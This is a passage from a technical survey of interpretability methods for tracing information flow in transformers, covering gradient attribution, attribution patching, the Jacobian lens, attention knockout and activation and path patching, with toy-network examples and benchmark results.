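| Specific to answers for one relation, such as capitals | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to the answer for one fact | 11 | 99 |

Heads specific to one answer changed roles most often. Their overlap between the last snapshot and the finished model was only 0.2, where 1 means identical sets. Most of the training took place between these two checkpoints, which were taken at 838 billion and about 2.7 trillion tokens, although Hakimi and colleagues treat them as neighbouring. A fixed threshold can also exaggerate turnover, because a head close to the threshold can switch roles without changing much.

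They argue that the method avoids self-repair, in which other components make up for one that an experimenter has removed. This is true because the method removes nothing, but for the same reason the graphs cannot show whether the model needs a head. They did not compare their graphs with patching, which would have taken too much compute for 40 snapshots of a model this size.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

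A single backward pass, as used in training, gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation in the network. Each gradient accounts for every path from its activation to the output, including paths through the attention keys. Multiplying an activation by its gradient gives a score called gradient times input, which estimates how much the activation contributes to the output.

Both measures fail in the toy network. The output r stays at 1 as long as x is above 0.9. Since x is 2, a slight change in any value has no effect on r, so the gradient is 0 for A, B and C. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the same problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat.

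Their solution, integrated gradients, requires a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, and multiplies this average by the difference between them:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Suppose the baseline sets all three values in the toy network to 0 and the attention weights stay fixed. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the actual values, the sum is 2α, so the output rises until α reaches 0.45 and is flat from there. During the rise, the output's slope with respect to B's value is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The average slope over the whole line is 0.45 × 0.22 = 0.1, and multiplying by B's value of 5 gives 0.5. C also gets 0.5, and A gets 0 because its value is the same as in the baseline. Ranked by average slope alone, A would come first, with 0.3.

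The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, here 1 − 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. How the scores divide this difference depends on the baseline. If B already has its value of 5 in the baseline, x starts at 1 and the output does not change between the baseline and the input, so C gets 0 instead of 0.5.

Completeness also doesn't guarantee that an input with a score of 0 is unnecessary. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x_1, x_2) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x_1, although the output would be 0 without x_2. They mention an alternative from economics that averages over the possible orders of adding the inputs and assigns half the output to each. They consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

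### Attribution patching

Gradients can also estimate the result of activation patching without running it. Let a be an activation in the original run, a′ the same activation in the run on the contrast input, and M the output of interest, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The estimated effect of replacing a with a′ is

ΔM ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Neel Nanda introduced this method as attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to the connections between components, such as the link from one head's output to a later head's input. For a connection from u to v, the formula multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. This version is called edge attribution patching (EAP). Its edges join components rather than token positions, so a high score shows that one head passes information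 to another, but not which positions the information moves between.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. Patching each one takes a separate run, while attribution patching scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. Suppose all values in the toy network's contrast run are 0. The slope in the original run is zero, so the estimated effect of replacing any value is 0, even though replacing B and C together would lower the output from 1 to 0. With the slope from the contrast run, the estimated effect of restoring B is 0.2 × 5/0.9, or 1.11, close to the true effect of 1. C has the same estimate, so the two add up to 2.22, but restoring both raises the output only to 1.

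#### Agreement with real patching

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. On two tasks, they still recovered known circuits in GPT-2 small better than ACDC did.

Later comparisons have found anything from close agreement to none. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of 0.006 for the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large on the names task. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, two models that control robots.

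The most systematic test is by Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they measured the average error of the estimates for the five attention heads with the largest real effects. The error was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects. They trace most of it to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. Corrections that only consider the curvature at the patched component cannot fix this, and one they tried increased the error to more than 750%.

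#### Corrections

Integrated gradients help here too. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) blended the embeddings of the two inputs in five steps and averaged the gradients, a method they call EAP-IG. In the toy network with a zero baseline, only the first two of the five steps are at points where the output is still rising, so B and C get 0.44 each instead of 0.5. In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than plain EAP's on many tasks, even though both methods' circuits shared most of their components with known circuits.

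The more accurate version that computes a separate path for each head is expensive. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days of GPU time per task for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their own method adds a term for the curvature of the output:

ΔM ≈ δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. On the names task in Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the change into five steps lowered it to 3.5%. The gains on factual questions were small. Even with five steps, the error in the same model fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. A single step can also overshoot, as it did in Pythia-410M, where the error on the names task rose from 22% to 47%.

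A high ratio of the curvature term to the first estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, and its ratio was high. This check fails in the toy network, because the output is flat around x = 2 and both terms are zero.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two reasons gradient attribution can miss important components. The softmax can be so saturated that its gradient almost vanishes, and positive and negative effects along different routes can cancel out. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) adds that lowering one attention weight raises the others, which can hide the importance of positions with similar content.

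Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing an output among its inputs. This raised the correlation for GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956. But their rules leave out influence through the keys because they treat the attention weights as constants, as information flow routes do. The improvement was also smaller for attention outputs than for feed-forward layers, and attention matters most for flow between positions.

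### Benchmark results

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on the same models and tasks. Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections as a circuit, replaces the activations passing through the rest with those from a contrast input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes. The score is the average distance from the full model's behaviour across these sizes, so 0 is perfect.

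| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |

EAP-IG was the best method on average. Information flow routes scored much lower, and below a random ranking in three of the eleven combinations of model and task. This is probably partly because the benchmark tests for importance relative to a contrast, while the routes measure importance overall. In a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit, the routes identified the circuit's connections as well as EAP-IG did, scoring 0.71, where chance is about 0.5.

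Real patching did poorly on Qwen-2.5, possibly because it takes so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer examples. It also tests one connection at a time, and those results may not predict what happens when thousands of connections change together.

The benchmark's good scores for EAP are compatible with the large errors Zhang and Wang found, because a circuit depends only on the ranking. On factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching ranked the heads better than in any other case they report, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but its error for the top five heads was still 52%. Attribution patching can therefore be useful for finding heads worth testing even when it estimates their importance poorly.

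### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a matrix of gradients that shows how each entry of one vector changes with each entry of another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, uses Jacobians in a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read out which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce.

Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t. A small change there affects the final layer at the same position and at every later position t′. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians of all these effects:

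J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average covers all source positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble training data. The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual final steps, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the matrix that normally converts the last layer's vectors into token scores, and norm is the normalisation applied before it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but words such as "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked high in the lens.

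An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies the final steps directly. It gives similar results in the last layers but is much harder to interpret in earlier ones, where the model represents information differently. The J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model, and it only covers concepts that correspond to a single token.

#### What averaging keeps and discards

The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and how it uses the concept in that prompt. For example, information about Portugal might raise the score of "Portuguese" in a question about language and the score of "Lisbon" in one about capitals. Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts largely removes effects specific to particular prompts, so Gurnee and colleagues interpret the average as a general disposition. But the average alone doesn't guarantee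 that an effect is general, because a slope of 0.4 in every prompt gives the same average as a slope of 4 in one prompt out of ten and 0 in the rest.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) offers a mathematical justification for the J-lens. If activations followed a normal distribution, the average slope would equal the slope of the best linear fit, by a result related to Stein's lemma, and the J-lens would be the best linear prediction of the model's later output. Real activations and networks depart from the assumptions behind this result, and the paper derives the resulting errors.

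Averaging removes all information about where content went in a particular run. Suppose the toy network's attention weights are always the same and its output is below its cap in half of all prompts. In those prompts, the slopes for A, B and C are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.22, which average 0.37. Over all prompts, the average is 0.19. The lens applies this one number everywhere, so a value of 5 scores about 0.93 at any of the three positions. In the actual run, the slope is 0, and A has three times the attention weight of B.

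The same is true of a real model. Later text doesn't change the vector at "Lisbon" in "Ana grew up in Lisbon", and J_ℓ is fixed, so if the lens shows "Portugal" there, it will show it whatever question follows. The reading may be evidence that the country is available, but it cannot show that any later position has used it.

The average may not reflect any effect on later positions, because it includes the effect on the prediction at the source position, which involves no movement between positions. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version that leaves out all effects on future tokens and got qualitatively the same results.

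#### The J-space

Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises the token's lens score most directly. These vectors are the rows of W_U J_ℓ. They outnumber the residual stream's dimensions, so combining enough of them could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding positive multiples of a small number k of J-lens vectors. They usually set k to no more than 25, about the number they found to be meaningfully active at once, though they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

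The J-space part of an activation is found by searching for the combination of k vectors that comes closest to it. This part typically accounts for a small share of the variance in activations, and never more than 10%. It has been proposed as the model's workspace, which would fit the theory's requirement of limited capacity. But k is limited by definition, so the small number of vectors is not itself evidence of a bottleneck. The low share of variance is measured, and it shows that most of what the model represents lies outside the proposed workspace.

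### Contributions, slopes and missing edges

Information flow routes describe what went into a sum. Gradients, attribution patching and the J-lens are based on how the output responds to very small changes, even when they average over many inputs. None of these methods tests what the model would do if an edge were absent. In the toy network, information flow routes and integrated gradients both assign half of the total to B. Yet if B's contribution is removed and the others stay the same, x falls from 2 to 1 and the output is still 1. The scores correctly describe where the sum came from, but they would poorly predict the effect of removing B's contribution.

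Researchers often combine the two approaches. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes ranking the edges with a fast attribution method and then intervening on the model to confirm the most promising ones.

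## Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks chosen attention edges between token positions while a model runs and measures how the output changes. The results can mislead because blocking an edge also disturbs the rest of the attention computation, and because information can often reach the same position by more than one route.

### The procedure

Knockout extends the causal mask to edges that the model would normally use. To measure how much position i depends on reading position j, an experimenter takes four steps:

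1. Run the model normally and record p, the probability of its answer.
2. Choose a window of consecutive layers and set the score s_ij to minus infinity before the softmax in every head there.
3. Run the model again, record the new probability p′, and compute the relative change, (p′ − p)/p.
4. Repeat with the window at other depths, to see in which layers the edge matters.

If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the relative change is −60%. The experimenter can block a group of positions, such as all the words of a name, instead of a single position j.

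Blocking attention from position i to position j in a single layer often has little effect, because the same information can move from j to i in a neighbouring layer. Blocking a wider window of layers reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because the information may have reached i before the window or may still reach it through a third position that can attend to j.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

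Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The sentences came from CounterFact, a collection of facts, each with a subject (Beats Music), a relation (being owned by) and an attribute (Apple). They tested a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They used only the sentences that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They blocked attention in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

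Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, and the drop came in earlier layers. The order was the same whether the subject came at the start of the sentence or later. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject afterwards.

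Within the subject, the last token matters most, and it is the only one that can attend to the whole name. GPT-2 usually kept its prediction when the prompt's last position could attend to that token but to no other part of the subject. Blocking attention to that token typically reduced the prediction's probability by 50 to 100%.

Blocking the relation words in GPT-2 had a large effect when the window covered nine layers but no noticeable effect when it covered only one. Information about the relation probably arrives over several layers, and the model can do without any one of them.

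Attention knockout does not show what information the last position takes from the subject, so Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the last subject token into vocabulary scores, much as the logit lens does. In GPT-2's upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were words that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man" they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Most of these associations came from the early feed-forward layers. Cancelling the contributions of ten of those layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention contributions reduced it by less than 30%. The right answer was not prominent among the associations. When an attention layer later ranked it first, its average rank at the subject had been about 1,000. They conclude that the last position uses the relation to select one of many attributes.

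This result concerns what information is available as well as what the model uses. When the subject comes first, the causal mask guarantees that the model computes the subject's associations without information from the later words that determine which association is relevant. However, like the logit lens, these vocabulary scores are less reliable in earlier layers.

### Redistributed attention

Attention weights must sum to 1, so masking one position raises the weights of all the others. If position j is masked for position i, the weight i places on every other position k changes from A_ik to A_ik/(1 − A_ij). In the toy network, A has a weight of 0.6, so masking it multiplies the weights of B and C by 2.5. The table compares how the collected sum x changes under several masks and when the same weights are set to 0 after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged.

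| Blocked positions | x, masked before the softmax | x, zeroed after the softmax | Output r in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking A raises x from 2 to 5, although A contributes nothing. The component that reads x may never have received such a value in training. The cap on the output hides this problem. If the output were x itself, masking A would change it by 3 and masking B by only 0.75, so A would look four times as important as B, which supplies half of the sum.

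This side effect grows with the weight that the mask removes. Masking a position with a weight of 0.02 barely changes the other weights, but masking an attention sink with a weight of 0.8 makes them five times as large. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the first position lowered the answer's probability whichever token was there. When they left that position visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation words shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks stayed in the same order, so their order is a more reliable finding than the percentages.

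Mamba models, which have no softmax, offer a useful comparison. They carry forward a fixed-size state, as most layers of Kimi K3 do. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) wrote the influence of each position on each later one as a matrix entry, and blocked an edge by setting its entry to 0. The entries do not have to sum to 1, so blocking one leaves the others unchanged. The main test used 672 CounterFact facts that all the compared models knew, and blocked edges in windows of nine layers.

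In every model, blocking information flow from the subject to the last position in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the answer. GPT-2 and nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models depended strongly on the first position, but the Mamba models did not, which supports the view that much of the first-position effect comes from the softmax. The Mamba models depended on the relation words mainly in later layers, so the order that Geva and colleagues found does not hold for language models in general.

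The size of a knockout effect can be hard to interpret. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last position in Mamba-1 from reading itself in the last nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, even where it had been low. They have no explanation for this. Blocking an edge cannot give the model new information, so a change in probability does not measure how much information the edge carried.

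They acknowledge that knockout is "not ecological", meaning that it puts the model in an unnatural state. It also blocks consecutive layers together, so it could miss a pattern scattered across separate layers. In their smallest Mamba models, the nine blocked layers made up 37.5% of the network, and the damage was much more general than in larger models.

Setting weights to 0 after the softmax avoids redistribution, but the weights then sum to less than 1, which also never happens in normal operation. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, avoids both problems by leaving the attention weights alone. It instead replaces a token's vector after the first few layers with an average over many inputs that contain the same token. The average retains what the model normally computes from the token itself but contains no information about the other tokens in the current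 input.

### Edges that guide attention

A knockout removes all the information an attention edge carries, so a drop in performance shows that the edge mattered but not what information passed along it. For example, suppose the model no longer correctly predicts which language Ana spoke as a child when a knockout stops the last position from attending to "Lisbon". The edge may have carried the country, or only the name of the city.

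It may also have helped the model find information elsewhere. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a name from a short prompt, using 100 names and five prompt templates. They let the last position attend to the name but stopped the tokens in between from doing so by zeroing attention weights after the softmax. Almost half the time, the model then referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the templates it often failed altogether, for example answering "Mouse" when the name was "Nobel".

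In those two templates, the last position's attention to the name had fallen sharply in the late layers. When the researchers reset it to its original level, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. The blocked edges had mattered because they helped the last position attend to the name, and the name could still travel along the direct edge. Zeroing weights after the softmax keeps the other weights constant only in that attention operation. As this experiment shows, the changed vectors can still change attention weights in later layers.

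### Direct and relayed flow

An experimenter can test whether content travels directly or through intermediate positions by blocking progressively larger groups of positions from attending to the same source. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Back to the Question* with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They showed it one relevant image and five irrelevant ones, followed by a multiple-choice question. The irrelevant images often led it to a wrong answer, even when the prompt named the relevant image.

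They collected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with the relevant image alone but not with the other five present. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it with the options in every rotated order. They then blocked attention to the irrelevant images and counted how many of these questions the model got right again:

| Positions that cannot read the irrelevant images | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–27 | All layers |
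|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last position only | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| All text after the images | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% |
| Every other position | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% |

Each group of attending positions includes the group above it. Blocking only the direct edges to the last position corrected almost no answers. Blocking the edges to all text positions in the middle layers corrected the answers to nearly half of the questions, so most of the interference seems to pass through the words of the question and the instructions. The rest of the gain from blocking every position must involve positions among the images, including those of the relevant image, which can attend to any irrelevant image that comes before it.

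The 3% doesn't measure how much content travels directly, because the relays stay open when the direct edges are blocked and may be enough to cause the error on their own. Closing the relays and leaving the direct edges open would show what the direct edges can do alone, but none of the study's masks does this.

These results are more convincing than most knockout results because the intervention corrects wrong answers. Many disturbances can make a model fail, but few would happen to restore the right answer under every order of the options. Masking the text edges in layers 9 to 17 also broke only 5% of the answers that had been right despite the irrelevant images.

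Another mask, which stopped every image from attending to anything before it, corrected 10% of the wrong answers but made 57% of the right ones wrong. Besides separating the images from one another, this mask blocked their attention to the first position, an attention sink, so redistributed attention may explain some of the new errors.

### Masking sentences in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so we learn little about how their argument develops by blocking attention between single tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) masked whole sentences instead. They used 20 solutions that the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote to ten difficult maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they prevented all later tokens from attending to it, in all layers and heads, and measured how much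 the predictions in each later sentence changed.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first gives 20, counting four for each of the five digits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. Masking the sentence that introduces a check of the first answer strongly affected two later sentences. One points out the mismatch between 20 and 19, and the other explains that leading zeros do not count.

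The method works only if masking a sentence doesn't put the model in a state so unusual that its predictions become meaningless. To check this, Bogdan and colleagues compared the results with those of a method that doesn't alter attention. They had the model write the rest of the solution 100 times from a given sentence onwards, and compared continuations that kept the sentence with those that replaced it with one of different meaning. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, and the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions.

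The researchers consider these correlations substantial because the rewriting measurements also include indirect effects and random noise. But a correlation of 0.20 is weak evidence for any single link between two sentences. Masking a sentence also doesn't block access to a result that the model restates later, because subsequent tokens can still attend to the restatement.

### How much upper layers depend on other positions

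Early knockout results suggested that the last position has received most of the information it needs well before the top of the network. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this in four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. They changed the vectors at all earlier positions instead of masking attention edges. In one experiment, they froze these vectors at some layer, so that higher layers used the old version. In another, they replaced them with random vectors of the same length.

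On questions about capital cities, freezing the vectors for the top half of the layers did almost no harm, and neither did using random vectors in the top 30%. When the vectors for "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" were replaced in lower layers with those for "France" from another prompt, the models answered "Paris". When they were replaced in the top third of the layers, the models still answered "Rome".

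Freezing and random vectors test different claims. Upper layers can still read the content of frozen vectors, so the freezing experiment shows only that later positions do not need the results of further processing at earlier ones. A later study, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025), supports this claim in a much larger model. It tested the effect of skipping single layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions in maths word problems. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the computation at later positions, apart from some layers at the very top, but the same layers were important for the prediction at their own position. Content that a model first computes in its upper layers therefore seems to have little influence on later positions within the pass, so we would expect content broadcast across positions to form by about the middle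 of the network.

Whether upper layers need to read other positions depends more on the task. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz already found exceptions. On simple sums, random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph, random vectors hurt Mistral 7B's performance even near the top.

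He and colleagues found that models clearly depend on late layers to copy a name. Blocking attention to the name in an eight-layer window caused few or no failures when the window was in the first half of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, but many when it was in the second half, especially just past the middle or near the end. The model never produced the name when only a window in the first half could attend to it, but nearly always did when a 12-layer window in the second half could. These results are compatible with those on capitals, since recalling an associated fact and repeating exact words may well depend on different layers.

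Training can also reduce a model's need to read the prompt in late layers. Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt hidden above layer 24 of 32, while generated tokens stayed visible in every layer. The model averaged 51.2 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 51.4 after the same training with full attention. Hiding the first token as well lowered the average to 49.1, which again shows how much damage removing an attention sink can do. With the cutoff at layer 16, maths scores fell sharply. Because the model could adapt to the mask, unfamiliar states are less of a concern than in an ordinary knockout. But the experiment shows what a model can learn to do without, which may differ from what the original model used.

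### What positive and null results show

If blocking an edge changes the answer, the model depended on that edge in some way on that input. But the answer may have changed because attention was redistributed to other positions, and an experimenter has to rule this out before concluding that the model depended on content from the source position. To help do so, the experimenter can leave the sink visible, repeat the test with weights zeroed after the softmax, and, as a control, block unrelated positions that receive the same total weight. Even a well-controlled positive result does not identify the content, so it cannot give a value of U(c, t), which requires changing one particular content c.

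If the answer stays the same, the model can produce it without the blocked edges. But the information may still have moved between the positions in other layers or through an intermediate position, or other components may have compensated for the loss.

A null result is most informative when the mask stops all later positions from attending to a given position, in every layer. Nothing computed at that position can then reach the rest of the text, so an unchanged answer shows that the model can do the task without it. The model may still use the position when it is unmasked, just as the toy network uses B even though masking B alone leaves r at 1.

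## Activation patching, necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on another input, so the experimenter can choose which information changes, unlike in a knockout. For example, if the two inputs differ only in the landmark they name, the patch tests where the model uses information about the landmark. Patching is therefore better suited than knockout to measuring U(c, t), the effect of one content on one task.

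### The procedure

The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The prompts need the same number of tokens, so that their positions correspond. The experiment then has five steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. This is the normal run, which many papers call the clean run.
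2. Run the model on the second prompt and record the output. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the model on the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the normal run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat with other layers, positions or components.

A common metric is the logit difference D, the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The patching effect is the share of the lost difference that the patch restores:

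effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_normal − D_corrupted)

If D is 4 in the normal run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the effect is 3.5/7, or 0.5.

The activation can be the output of a single attention head or feed-forward layer, or the whole residual stream at one position. Patching the residual stream is the most direct test of flow between positions. The model predicts the city at "in", so if a patch at "Tower" after layer 10 changes the prediction, attention above layer 10 must have carried information from "Tower" to a later position.

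### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used an early form of patching to study where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In their method, causal tracing, the corrupted run uses the same prompt as the normal run but adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. It lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts.

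Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. This agrees with the knockout results of Geva and colleagues.

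The restored vector contains the subject's name as well as any facts the model has recalled about it, so restoring it does not by itself show that the model has recalled "Seattle" there. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by restoring the vector while keeping the later feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The feed-forward layers in between seem to add something that the rest of the model depends on.

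### Path patching

An ordinary patch to a head's output can affect every later component. Path patching limits the effect to the connection between a sender and a receiver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to find the circuit that GPT-2 small uses in the names task, where it must complete a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". To test whether one head influences another directly, they proceeded as follows:

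1. Run the model on the original prompt and on one with three unrelated names, and save both sets of activations.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt, and hold all other heads at their original outputs. The change can now reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the feed-forward layers. Save the receiver's input.
3. Run the original prompt once more with this saved input at the receiver, and let all later layers respond normally.

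They worked backwards from the output. Three heads that directly raised the score of "Mary", called name movers, copied names to the last position and gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. They then made the name movers' queries the receivers, and found four earlier heads that read from the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from "John". These four heads mainly transmit whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. The second "John" therefore affects the answer by changing where the name movers attend, which ordinary patching at that position would not reveal. The full circuit had 26 heads.

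Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the residual stream. Its output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, in which the input x occurs four times, once for each route. Treating these as separate inputs gives

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

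Changing only x₃ tests the route through both layers and leaves the other three routes intact. To test a hypothesis about which routes matter, the experimenter gives all other routes a different input and measures how much the model's loss changes.

They applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which is one of the best-understood ways models move information between positions. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model that can do this predicts "athan". On the standard account, one head marks the position of "athan" as coming after "N", and a later induction head uses the mark to find that position and copy its token. In a small two-layer model without feed-forward layers, the routes in this account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the model's two induction heads. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%.

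### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called denoising, patches a normal activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches a corrupted activation into a normal run to test whether the activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) emphasises that the two can give very different results.

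In the toy network, suppose the values at B and C fall from 5 to 0 in the corrupted run, while the attention weights stay fixed. A has a value of 0 in both runs, so patching it has no effect. The table shows the results for the standard reader, whose output is min(x/0.9, 1), and for a threshold reader, whose output is 1 if x is at least 1.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Experiment | x | Standard reader | Threshold reader |
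|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising B or C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Noising B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising B or C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denoising B and C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

B and C are each sufficient but not necessary for the standard reader, and each necessary but not sufficient for the threshold reader. An experimenter who used only noising would wrongly conclude that the standard reader uses neither position, and one who used only denoising would make the same mistake about the threshold reader. B and C supply all the information in both cases.

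Noising B and denoising C put the network in the same state, with B corrupted, C normal and x equal to 1. The results differ only because noising compares this state with the normal run, while denoising compares it with the corrupted run. Necessity and sufficiency therefore depend on context. Noising shows whether the model needs B when everything else is normal, and denoising shows whether B is enough when everything else that differs between the prompts is corrupted.

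Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two cases as OR gates and AND gates, and expect both in real transformers. Components that back each other up form an OR gate, as would several positions that hold the same content. Components that depend on one another form an AND gate. They imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's output alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron's output brings back the answer. Denoising therefore misses the head, which is the only component that moves information between positions, but noising detects it.

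*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also recommends testing both directions. A patch that changes the output shows that the experimenter can control the behaviour from that site, but other sites may work equally well, and the model may not need the chosen one. To detect an OR gate by noising, or an AND gate by denoising, the experimenter also has to patch several components together, as the rows for B and C in the table show.

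### Effects of the corruption method and the metric

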